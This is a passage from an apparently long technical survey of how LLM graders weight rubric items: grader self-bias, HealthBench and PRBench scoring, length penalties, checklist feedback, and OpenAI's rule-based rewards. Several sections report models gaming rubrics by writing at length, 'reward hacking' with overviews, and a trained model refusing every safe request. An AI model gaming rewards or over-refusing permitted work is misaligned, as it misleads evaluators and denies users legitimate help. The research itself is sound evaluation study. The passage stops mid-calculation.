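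GPT-5's ratio is hard to interpret because GPT-5 was right about 97% of the time, so the ratio compares small error rates, and its own failed programs may contain subtler mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and 0 in the easiest. A model may misread a problem the same way when grading code as when writing it. That would be a shared blind spot more than a preference, but it would have the same effect in training, where a model graded by a related model would get credit for mistakes both models make.

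On HealthBench, where items need more judgment, GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points too high relative to how it scored other models. The reference grades came from a majority vote of five models rather than from code. The bias was stronger on items about communication and emergency referrals, and on items that describe faults. The two Llama graders, however, were less likely to overrate their own responses than those of other models. On IFEval, a majority vote across five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias was slightly worse when graders scored one item at a time than when they scored the whole list.

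### Changes in wording

Rewording a rule can change a grader's verdict even when the rule's meaning stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had graders read a record of an AI agent's actions and a safety policy, then call the behaviour safe or unsafe. They reworded the policy by rearranging sentences, substituting synonyms or moving exceptions to the front, and three people checked that each new version meant the same as the original. Graders sometimes give different verdicts on identical instructions, so the researchers also repeated the original instructions and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between those runs from the share that changed after rewording.

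Moving the exceptions changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond this baseline, and rearranging sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Averaged over the three kinds of rewording, the extra changes ranged from 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini to 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra changes, but its verdicts differed in 6.3% of comparisons between identical runs.

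Weng and colleagues report that replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of graders' verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. These numbers don't support their conclusion that graders react about as strongly to meaningless rewording as to real changes in policy.

A consistent verdict can also be wrong. In one case, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the grader labeled the refusal unsafe every time it was given the original policy. The verdict changed to safe only when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception within the policy. This effect may matter less for one-sentence rubric items, which rarely have exceptions to move, but their writers still have to choose synonyms and sentence order.

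## Points set by experts in benchmarks

The simplest way to weight an item is to have the expert who writes it also set its point value. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does this for health advice. It has 5,000 conversations that each end with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (Berger, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI developed the benchmark with 262 physicians across 60 countries.

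Each conversation has its own rubric. There are 48,562 items in all, or about ten per conversation. A merit earns up to 10 points and a fault costs up to 10. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official scoring procedure:

1. A language model decides separately whether each item holds.
2. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points of the items that hold, divided by the sum of the positive points.
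3. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

Step 2 is the weighted sum from the ibuprofen example, so a reply can score below zero. Negative scores count in full towards the average. In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 0.0% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Its true average was probably negative, but the published score doesn't show how far below zero it was.

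Every conversation counts equally, so the value of a point depends on how many points the conversation's merits total. A 5-point item adds 0.25 to the conversation's score if the merits total 20 points, but 0.05 if they total 100. A physician who adds merits to a rubric therefore makes the existing ones count for less.

### Example-specific and consensus items

Some HealthBench items are example-specific and apply to only one conversation. Others are physician-consensus items, which at least two physicians have validated. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the consensus items to test whether a reply gets the main decision right. Two consensus items apply to the message "My baby has a fever", and one of them requires that the reply not bury its advice to seek care in a long text.

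Models' scores are much closer together on the consensus items, as OpenAI's 2025 results show:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

All four models are old now, but the pattern in their scores is still useful. GPT-4o trails GPT-5-thinking by 35 points on the whole benchmark but by only 7 on the consensus items. It usually met the basic requirements that physicians agreed on but missed much of the detail they wanted in particular replies. The two kinds of item can also rank models differently. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores slightly higher than the larger model on consensus items, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on rubrics can raise one score while lowering the other.

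### Two ways to count faults

HealthBench subtracts points for faults but leaves faults out of the divisor. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for every fault that a response avoids, and divide by the points of all items, ignoring minus signs:

R = (points for merits present + points for faults avoided) / (points for all merits and faults)

In the ibuprofen example, the first weights were 6, 3 and 1 for the merits A, B and C, and −4 for D, a false claim. The two conventions give these scores:

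| Response | Subtracting faults | Crediting avoided faults |
|---|---|---|
| X: meets A | 6/10 = 0.60 | (6 + 4)/14 = 0.71 |
| Y: meets B and C | 4/10 = 0.40 | (4 + 4)/14 = 0.57 |
| Meets A, B and C but makes a false claim | (10 − 4)/10 = 0.60 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Empty reply | 0/10 = 0.00 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| Makes a false claim and nothing else | −4/10 = −0.40 | 0/14 = 0.00 |

Crediting avoided faults gives a higher score unless the response is already perfect or the rubric has no faults, in which case the scores are equal. If the merits in a rubric total P points and the faults total N, then

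score with credit for avoided faults = (P × HealthBench score + N) / (P + N)

Crediting avoided faults changes the size of the gaps between responses to the same prompt, but never their order. Across prompts, it can change which model has the higher average. Suppose one rubric lists no faults, and another lists faults worth as many points as its merits. Under HealthBench's formula, model L scores 0.4 and 0.6 on the two rubrics, and model M scores 0.6 and 0.3, so L leads with an average of 0.50 to M's 0.45. Crediting avoided faults doesn't change the scores on the first rubric, but it raises L's score on the second to 0.8 and M's to 0.65, so M leads with an average of 0.625 to L's 0.60.

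*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,100 law and finance questions with rubrics by professionals in those fields, uses both conventions. Its overall scores follow HealthBench's formula. To compare models on one category of items, such as the disclosure of risks, it uses a formula algebraically the same as Mahmoud and colleagues'. Some rubrics have only faults in a category, so HealthBench's formula would have no positive points to divide by.

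They also point out that crediting avoided faults makes the score less sensitive to wording. If the ibuprofen rubric listed D as a merit ("contains no false claim", worth 4 points), X would score 10/14 = 0.71 under HealthBench's formula instead of 0.60. If avoided faults earn credit, X scores 0.71 with either wording.

HealthBench applies a lower limit of zero to the final average, but the training reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies it to each response. Under that reward, replies that would have scored −0.1 and −0.4 both get zero, so training does not favor the less harmful one.

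### The length penalty

A longer reply has more chances to meet an item, and the extra text doesn't lower the score unless some item penalises length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) measured this effect on its own scoring system by asking two models for concise, default and detailed replies. Scores rose by about 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of that increase may be deserved, since a detailed reply can be more useful.

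In 2026, Hicks and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench Professional. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it contains 525 cases in which a clinician asks for help, each with a rubric written by physicians. The benchmark adjusts scores for length, subtracting 0.0000294 for each character beyond 2,000, or about 2.9 percentage points per 1,000 characters (*MDIA*, 2026).

MDIA is a medical system made up of several cooperating models. Its developers shortened its replies in response, from an average of 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose. The cut reduces the penalty by 4.7 percentage points, so the score could have risen even if the replies met slightly fewer items. Cutting further would probably have lowered the score, because the shortest replies left out clinical details that the rubrics required. Replies under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between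 2,000 and 3,000.

The penalty is small compared with the value of an item. In the ibuprofen example, asking which tablets the user takes is worth 1 point out of 10, or 0.1. At HealthBench Professional's rate, a model could write about 3,400 extra characters to earn that point before the penalty cancelled the gain. The penalty discourages text that meets no items, but a model can still raise its score by covering every minor item at length.

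Adjusting scores for response length can change conclusions about training. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Apertus-70B, on medical questions and answers. Its HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, but after a length adjustment the rise was less than half as large, from 35.7% to 40.3%. Across the six models they trained, the main improvement was in completeness, and communication quality fell in four.

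*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that KMed-31B, a medical model from the Korean company NAVER, scored 51.5% on HealthBench Hard when it reasoned before replying, the highest unadjusted score in the comparison. The model it was built from scored 23.8%. NAVER had trained KMed-31B partly on rubrics of the same kind, with positive weights for merits and negative ones for errors, so the model may also have learned what such rubrics tend to reward. It scored an unadjusted 59.2% on HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 did better on that benchmark than doctors who had unlimited time and internet access.

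Scores from different reports are hard to compare because research groups don't all use the same grader. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B, for example, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* used GPT-4.

A length penalty acts as another weight, but it applies the same rate to every conversation, while the physicians set points for each one individually. A response gets the same 2,000-character allowance whether the clinician needs a dose or a full treatment plan.

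### How experts choose the points

The 182 professionals who wrote PRBench's rubrics chose a level of importance for each item before choosing its points:

| Level | Points |
|---|---|
| Critically important | 8 to 10 |
| Important | 4 to 7 |
| Slightly important | 1 to 3 |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 |

Akyürek and colleagues say that choosing a level first reduces inconsistency, but experts who choose the same levels can still assign points that change which response scores higher. Suppose two experts agree that item A in the ibuprofen rubric is important and that B and C are slightly important. One gives them 7, 3 and 1 points, so X beats Y by 0.64 to 0.36. The other gives them 4, 3 and 2, so Y beats X by 0.56 to 0.44.

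A weighted sum can also rank a response that misses items labelled critically important above one that meets them all. PRBench defines these items as those "without which the response would fail to adequately address the prompt". One of its questions asks how to keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without being forced to sell. Four critically important items are worth 10 points each, including the formula for the liquidity ratio and at least three numerical warning signs. Four other items are worth 7 points each, including an explanation of how to swap assets for safer ones. Counting only these eight items, a response that meets all four 7-point items and two of the 10-point items scores 48/68 = 0.71, while one that meets all four 10-point items and one 7-point item scores 47/68 = 0.69.

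*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of machine learning papers, and it arranges its grading weights in a tree. It divides each paper's main results into parts, and divides those again until each item is small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Every part has a weight relative to the others on the same branch, and the score of a divided part is the weighted average of the parts directly below it. If a branch has 3 of the 5 points at the top level, and an item has 1 of the 4 points within that branch, the item counts for 3/5 × 1/4 = 15% of the total.

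PaperBench arranges its rubric items in a tree, so splitting a topic into more items doesn't make the topic count for more. One of its rubrics has 1,963 items, of which 1,815 check whether particular pieces of code ran. Those checks would make up 92% of the score in a flat list with equal points, but in the tree, the weights on the higher branches determine their share. HealthBench's rubrics are flat, so a physician who splits one piece of advice into three items has to reduce the points for each to keep the advice's total weight the same.

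Two engineers drafted each PaperBench rubric, and one of the original paper's authors then checked it. The process took many tens of hours per paper. The weights are meant to reflect importance, not difficulty. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid".

### Agreement on verdicts, items and points

Agreement has been measured best for verdicts, on which even old models agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts and several language models grade responses to 101 PRBench tasks. The macro-F1 score was 80.1 between o4-mini and the experts and 81.3 between the experts themselves, both higher than the corresponding scores that OpenAI reported for HealthBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored somewhat lower, at 76.5. On PaperBench, o3-mini's verdicts had an F1 score of 83 against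 human grades.

Independent experts reviewed PRBench's items and judged 93.9% of them well constructed, accurate and relevant. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, used a language model to check 1,135 HealthBench Professional items against clinical guidelines. Of the 985 items with clinical content, the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. Most of the others concerned points the guidelines didn't cover.

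None of these figures measures whether experts agree on the points. A guideline can support the view that a reply should mention a side effect without showing whether the mention deserves 2 points or 9. To test agreement directly, researchers could give a second group of experts the same items without the points, ask them to assign their own, and recalculate the models' scores from the existing verdicts. This would show whether experts differ enough to change any rankings.

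Some indirect evidence suggests that experts who agree on an overall verdict can still disagree about its parts. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues studied 576 pairs of medical replies where all the clinicians who compared a pair preferred the same reply. The same clinicians agreed much less about which reply was safer, with a kappa of 0.306, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

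## Importance weights set by hand or by a model

Experts can assign points to every item in a benchmark, but training sets are usually too large for that. The medical training set in *Rubrics as Rewards* contains about 155,000 items. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model label each item's importance and chose one number for each label by hand. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues had a model choose the numbers.

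### From labels to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues' method has six steps:

1. A generator, either o3-mini or GPT-4o, writes the items for a prompt and labels the importance of each.
2. A fixed table turns the labels into weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.8 for pitfall.
3. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 responses to the prompt.
4. A grader, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each response meets each item.
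5. The reward is the total weight of the items that the response meets, divided by the total weight of all the items.
6. GRPO makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

The generator also writes a number beside each label, but the reward uses the fixed table. Under the generator's instructions, a response that misses an essential item is invalid. With the table's weights, missing one essential item only lowers the weighted sum by 1.0, less than the 1.4 for missing two important items. Across the medical training set, essential items make up only about 43% of the total weight.

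Pitfall items have a positive weight, so an item that describes a mistake rewards responses that make it. The generator's instructions ask for such items, which begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The sodium bicarbonate rubric, whose seven weights add up to 5.2, shows how this can affect a score. Suppose one response calculates the full dose from the patient's data and recommends giving all of it, with no warning. Another recommends the safer partial dose and explains why, but skips the calculation. Each response meets one essential and one important item.

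The pitfall item then determines which response scores higher. It is worded "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", so a grader that applies it literally credits the dangerous response for omitting those risks. The dangerous response scores 2.5/5.2 = 0.48, and the safe one scores 1.7/5.2 = 0.33. If the formula credited responses for avoiding the pitfall, the two scores would swap.

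### Explicit and implicit aggregation compared

Steps 4 and 5 are explicit aggregation, here with only positive weights:

R_explicit = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Implicit aggregation replaces both steps with a single rating:

R_implicit = f(prompt, response, all items with their labels)

Here f is the grader itself. It reads the whole rubric and chooses an integer from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. Its instructions are to consider all the items "holistically" and to give a lower score to a response that violates several of them, but they don't specify how much an essential item should count.

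Gunjal and colleagues compared these rewards with three simpler ones. In the first, the grader rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the second, it rated the response against a reference answer. The third used the same four equally weighted items for every prompt, covering correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness. They tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench prompts and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

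| Reward used in training | HealthBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic rating | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Four generic items | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Explicit, items from o3-mini | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Explicit, items from GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Implicit, items from o3-mini | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Implicit, items from GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The best implicit results are 28% and 13% higher, in relative terms, than those from the holistic rating. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, the largest gains are 31% and 7%. The science figures are less reliable because the standard deviation across four test runs was 1 to 5 points.

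Implicit aggregation, which leaves the weighing to the grader, beat explicit aggregation with both sets of items. This is more surprising on HealthBench, which itself scores responses with a weighted sum, so one might expect training on a weighted sum to be better preparation.

It beat the rating against a reference answer by a much smaller margin, less than half a point on HealthBench and less than one point on GPQA-Diamond. The generator had written the rubrics from reference answers, so turning an answer into a rubric may have added little. Explicit aggregation did worse than the reference rating on both tests.

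Rubrics did help weak graders. In a separate comparison on medical prompts, a model trained with a small grader, Qwen-7B-Instruct, scored 26.7% when the grader had rubrics and 22.0% when it gave holistic ratings. The score with rubrics also beat the 25.3% that GPT-4o-mini achieved without them. So rubric items can give a grader useful information even when the weighting is left to the grader.

The importance labels seem to have mattered much less. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them from the rubrics used for implicit aggregation, the trained model scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Another version of the paper reports a smaller difference in the same direction. Using only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. The less important items evidently helped the grader, even without labels identifying them.

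### Why the overall rating may have worked better

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a grader can adjust the balance between items to suit each prompt, while a fixed table gives every important item 0.7 on every prompt. A grader that sees the whole rubric can also interpret a badly worded item correctly. It would probably treat the bicarbonate pitfall as a description of a mistake, whereas the formula adds 0.8 regardless. Switching the generator from o3-mini to GPT-4o raised the HealthBench score by 4.2 points under explicit aggregation but by only 0.9 under implicit aggregation, as one would expect if the grader was compensating for flawed items.

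A third possibility is that a weighted sum keeps paying for additions after they have stopped being useful. NAVER compared the two methods while training its medical model, and *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives the scores after 200 steps:

| Benchmark | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
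| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

Explicit aggregation scored higher on both benchmarks, but only before the scores were adjusted for length. Its responses were about twice as long as those trained with implicit aggregation, and they met 89.6% of the positive items, compared with 72.9%. NAVER chose implicit aggregation. Its explanation for the difference is that an overall rating stops rising once further items no longer improve the grader's judgment of the response, while a sum rewards every remaining item. On this evidence, explicit aggregation was better at getting the model to satisfy the rubric, but the rubric didn't penalize length enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also got better medical results by replacing the sum with one overall score for the same items, although this helped little in science.

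None of these experiments isolates the effect of the weights. Moving from explicit to implicit aggregation also replaces yes/no answers with a ten-point scale and lets the grader account for how items relate. Some of the benefit could come from partial credit or from adjusting for overlap between items.

### What an overall rating gives up

A developer who uses implicit aggregation can't change priorities just by recalculating scores. In the ibuprofen example, the clinic reversed the order of X and Y by changing three weights. With an overall rating, it would have to describe its new priorities to the grader, grade both responses again and check whether the grader had followed the description. Changing the labels may not have much effect, since removing them did no harm in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment.

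The rating also doesn't show which items the response met. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) analyses this loss of information for a grader that compares two responses. If the rubric has K equally important items, an overall verdict carries roughly 1/K² as much information about any one item as a comparison on that item alone, or about a hundredth with ten items. The overall verdict doesn't show whether the winner was better on that item or on the others.

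This argument against implicit aggregation is weaker than it seems, because in ordinary GRPO, explicit aggregation also combines all the answers into one number before the training algorithm uses them. A developer can still inspect or reweight the separate answers, but the trained model gets no more detail than it would from an overall rating.

Another drawback of whole-number ratings is that a scale with ten values will often give the same number to responses of somewhat different quality, especially late in training, when most are good. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues that a reward for GRPO should differ whenever responses differ in quality, because GRPO learns from differences within a group.

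### Checklist feedback

Viswanathan and colleagues use a similar weighted sum but a different form of training. The generator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes a checklist and gives each item an importance from 0 to 100. The same model then rates the response on each item from 0 to 100, using repeated sampling and sometimes a program. The response's score is the average of these ratings, weighted by importance.

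The model in training writes two responses to each prompt. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, and label the response with the higher overall score as better. They then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one and doesn't use a separate reward score during training.

Importance plays a limited role in this procedure. DPO uses only the label, so a weight has no effect unless it changes which response is preferred. In the ibuprofen example, X would be preferred whether it scored 0.6 to Y's 0.4 or 0.9 to Y's 0.1. The filter ignores importance, so a large difference on a minor item is enough to keep a pair. In a follow-up test, choosing pairs by the difference in overall score worked about equally well, as long as the researchers discarded no more than 40% of pairs. Discarding 90%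 did serious harm under either rule.

The generator's weights can also be too close together to set clear priorities. One checklist, for a question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service, assigns an importance of 100 to explaining the effect, 90 to logical flow, 80 to covering several effects, and 75 each to relevance and concision. The most important item counts for only a third more than the least important. No item in the paper's three sample checklists has an importance below 75.

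Viswanathan and colleagues set one weight by hand. They gave the maximum importance of 100 to the item on directness and tone, which they had added to every checklist to stop models from writing overviews instead of responses. On the dyspraxia checklist, this item accounts for 100 of 520 points, or 19%. An overview that failed it completely could still score 81 out of 100 by satisfying everything else, so the item discourages this kind of reward hacking but doesn't rule it out. It also overlaps with the items on relevance and concision, and the three together make up 48% of the total weight, more than the generator assigned to explaining the effect and covering several examples of it.

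### Results on five benchmarks

In their main experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. They compared checklist feedback with ratings from the same grader without a checklist, averaging both over 25 samples. They also tried two reward models: Skywork, which gives a single score, and ArmoRM, which combines scores for several attributes.

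| Benchmark | Before training | Grader, no checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 70.2 | **72.6** |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | **84.1** |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | **75.3** |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 44.4 | **50.3** | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 33.4 | **41.5** | 38.1 | 37.1 |

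The first three benchmarks test whether a response obeys specific constraints. The last two use general requests and measure how often a grader prefers the model's response to one from a reference model.

Checklist feedback beat the same grader without a checklist on all five benchmarks. Without one, the grader made the model worse on four. Its ratings could also fail to separate good responses from bad ones. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, it gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a response made up of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. This comparison changes both the items and the weighting, so it can't show what the importance weights contributed.

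Skywork scored highest on both benchmarks of general requests, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and 1.9 on Arena-Hard. ArmoRM also beat the checklist on AlpacaEval. But both reward models lowered the scores on FollowBench and strict IFEval. The checklist was the only method that improved the scores on every benchmark, though it gained only 0.1 points on strict IFEval. Its IFEval score rose from 75.0 to 77.3 on a looser measure that forgives minor formatting differences.

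The checklist's advantage was largest on requests that limited what the answer could be about. On FollowBench's content constraints, the checklist raised the success rate from 60.0% to 66.4%, while the Skywork reward model lowered it to 52.8%. Viswanathan and colleagues infer that checklists encourage a model to attend to the whole instruction. A reward model trained on general preferences may favour a response that people would like even if it ignores part of the request.

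For Qwen2.5-7B without its developers' instruction training, checklist feedback did better than training the model to imitate example conversations on IFEval, but worse on FollowBench. The share of FollowBench requests with every constraint met rose from 38.8% to 51.7% with checklist feedback and to 55.8% with imitation.

Checklist scores were also worse than the reward models at predicting human preferences in most categories of RewardBench, a set of labeled response pairs. On its safety questions, for example, the preferred response got the higher checklist score 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training. Yet training on checklist scores produced the better model on constrained requests. A reward that is less accurate on average can still be useful in training if it makes the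 right distinctions for a particular kind of task.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) extended checklist rewards to reinforcement learning, which Viswanathan and colleagues had left for future work. It trained Command R7B on checklists written by DeepSeek R1. The trained model's instruction following improved substantially, and its mathematics scores did not fall.

### How much the numbers matter

The effect of the weights is easiest to see when the items and verdicts stay fixed. Qian and colleagues had a generator score each item's importance from 1 to 5, then tried other ways to weight and combine the same verdicts, but none consistently improved accuracy. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared weights that the grader wrote for each task with a single set fixed by hand. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, with little difference in usefulness.

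Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, found a larger benefit when they changed how they asked for the weights. They suspected that a model has difficulty assigning many weights at once, so they had it choose the more important item in every pair, showing each pair in both orders. If the two answers agree, the more important item should have α times the weight of the other, where α is a number the researchers choose. If they disagree, the two items count as equally important.

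These ratios form a matrix, and the weights come from its principal eigenvector, a standard way to find the weights that best fit all the comparisons. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model repeats them once after being shown its earlier answers and reasons. A ten-item rubric needs 90 questions per round, but the weights can be reused for every response to the prompt.

With GPT-4.1 choosing the weights, accuracy averaged over six sets of response pairs was:

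| Source of the weights | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.0 |
| Numbers chosen by the model all at once | 73.2 |
| Importance labels, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* | 74.5 |
| Comparisons between pairs of items | 75.7 |

The model's numerical weights were barely better than no weights, and coarse labels worked better than either. The pairwise method's lead may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose α and the limit on contradictions separately for each benchmark. They report that accuracy stayed stable when α was 2 or higher.

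Changing α can reverse individual verdicts even when average accuracy stays stable. Suppose a model judges that, in the ibuprofen rubric, A matters more than B or C, and B matters more than C. If α is 2, the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and Y beats X by 0.51 to 0.49. If α is 3, the weights are 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, and X wins by 0.58 to 0.42. The model ranks the items, but the researchers' choice of α determines whether B and C together outweigh A.

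The weights also affected training results. Yang, Pan and colleagues used each set of scores as a GRPO reward for three small models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 30.1% to 33.8% with equal weights and to 37.7% with pairwise weights. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 42.1% to 43.7% with equal weights and to 46.4% with pairwise weights. Gunjal and colleagues saw no such benefit from their importance labels, but they tested the labels under implicit aggregation, where the grader can set its own priorities, rather than in a weighted sum, where the priorities come only from the weights.

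Yang, Pan and colleagues warn that the weighting model may lack the knowledge to compare the importance of items in specialised fields such as healthcare, and suggest that experts make some of the comparisons.

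## Weights fitted to a written policy: OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A developer can rank example responses and let an algorithm find item weights that reproduce the ranking, instead of choosing each weight by hand. OpenAI used this approach in its rule-based rewards, which teach a model when to refuse a request and how to word the refusal. Mu and colleagues described the method in 2024, from the written policy to the weights.

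### Forerunners: Sparrow and Constitutional AI

DeepMind had already based part of a reward on separate rules when it trained its chatbot Sparrow. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A human rater chatted with the model, tried to make it break a particular rule, and reported whether it had. The researchers used these reports to train a reward model that estimates whether a conversation breaks a given rule.

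The two main parts of Sparrow's reward were a score from a model trained on people's preferences and the average of the rule scores. The researchers put both on a similar scale before adding them. Every rule had the same weight, so making a threat counted the same as giving financial advice.

Raters agreed more when they judged conversations by specific rules than when they judged the same conversations by one general rule against harmful statements. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the same scale as kappa, was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general rule. But when raters tried to make the model break the general rule, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered.

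In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced people's judgments of harm with a language model's. They wrote 16 broad principles, many of them similar. For each pair of responses to a harmful request, they drew one principle at random, and the language model chose the response that fitted it better. They then trained a reward model on these choices and on people's judgments of helpfulness.

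The principles are drawn at random, so each has about the same influence on the labels. The reward model trained on those labels doesn't keep the principles separate, so a developer who wanted one to count for more would have to label the pairs again. Overtrained models became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

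Mu and colleagues thought that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" left too much to the language model's discretion. They also wanted to avoid turning rules into preference labels, because a reward model may fail to learn the rules from them. In one of their own experiments, annotators followed detailed safety instructions, but the first model trained on their ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe requests in the annotators' data included a refusal that was rated low, so the reward model had not learned that refusing them was a mistake.

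### From a written policy to features

The method starts from two written policies. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy assigns one of three response types to each category:

- A hard refusal has a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, and nothing more. A request for malware calls for one.
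- A soft refusal declines with more care. If a user asks for methods of self-harm, the model should acknowledge the user's emotional state and gently encourage them to seek help.
- For other requests, the model should comply. These include safe requests on sensitive subjects, such as classifying a text about a crime.

Mu and colleagues then wrote 21 yes/no items, which they call propositions. Some check for a short apology, judgmental language or disallowed content. The same item can be desirable in one response type and undesirable in another. For example, a soft refusal has to encourage the user to seek professional help, but a hard refusal should not.

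A grader model answers each item, and its probability of "yes" becomes a feature, or numeric input, for the scoring formula. OpenAI used a grader trained only to be helpful because it identified disallowed content more precisely.

The rules also sort responses into classes. In the paper's simplified version, a hard refusal is ideal if it doesn't judge the user and less good if it does. A response that complies is unacceptable. The full version has five classes, with separate ones for nonsensical replies and disallowed content.

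The software estimates the probability that a response belongs to each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant items, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the grader gives a response a 98% chance of refusing and a 5% chance of being judgmental. Using only those two items, the response's probability of being ideal is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93, its probability of being less good is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.05, and its probability of being unacceptable is the remaining 0.02.

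These class probabilities are also features, so the formula can reward a combination of qualities, which a weighted sum of separate items cannot do. An apology can earn credit on its own, but a response's probability of being ideal is high only if it has everything the policy requires. With the five classes included, the formula has 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the model should answer.

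### Ranked examples

The next step is to produce responses whose order is already known. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model writes four responses to specification. If the prompt calls for a hard refusal, they are:

1. a perfect refusal;
2. two refusals with randomly chosen faults, such as judgmental language;
3. a response with the disallowed content.

The behaviour policy determines how the responses rank, so nobody has to compare them. The software uses the item graders and other filters to check each response for the intended traits, and replaces any that lack them. This saves a lot of labour but could hide errors. If a grader consistently grades an item wrongly, the mistake affects both the choice of examples and the features, and the fit would not reveal it.

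### The formula and the hinge loss

The total reward for a response c to a prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_help(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + wₙφₙ(p, c)

R_help is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a feature, and each w is its weight. The fit looks for weights that make the total reward follow the policy's ranking. It does so by minimising the hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which one response ranks above the other:

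L(w) = average of max(0, 1 + R_total(p, worse) − R_total(p, better))

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better response leads by at least one point. Otherwise it adds the amount by which the lead falls short of one point.

Consider two refusals and a single item, "the response is judgmental". The helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 1.0 and a judgmental one 1.4, perhaps because the second is longer. The grader's probabilities of "judgmental" are 0.05 and 0.95. The loss for this pair is

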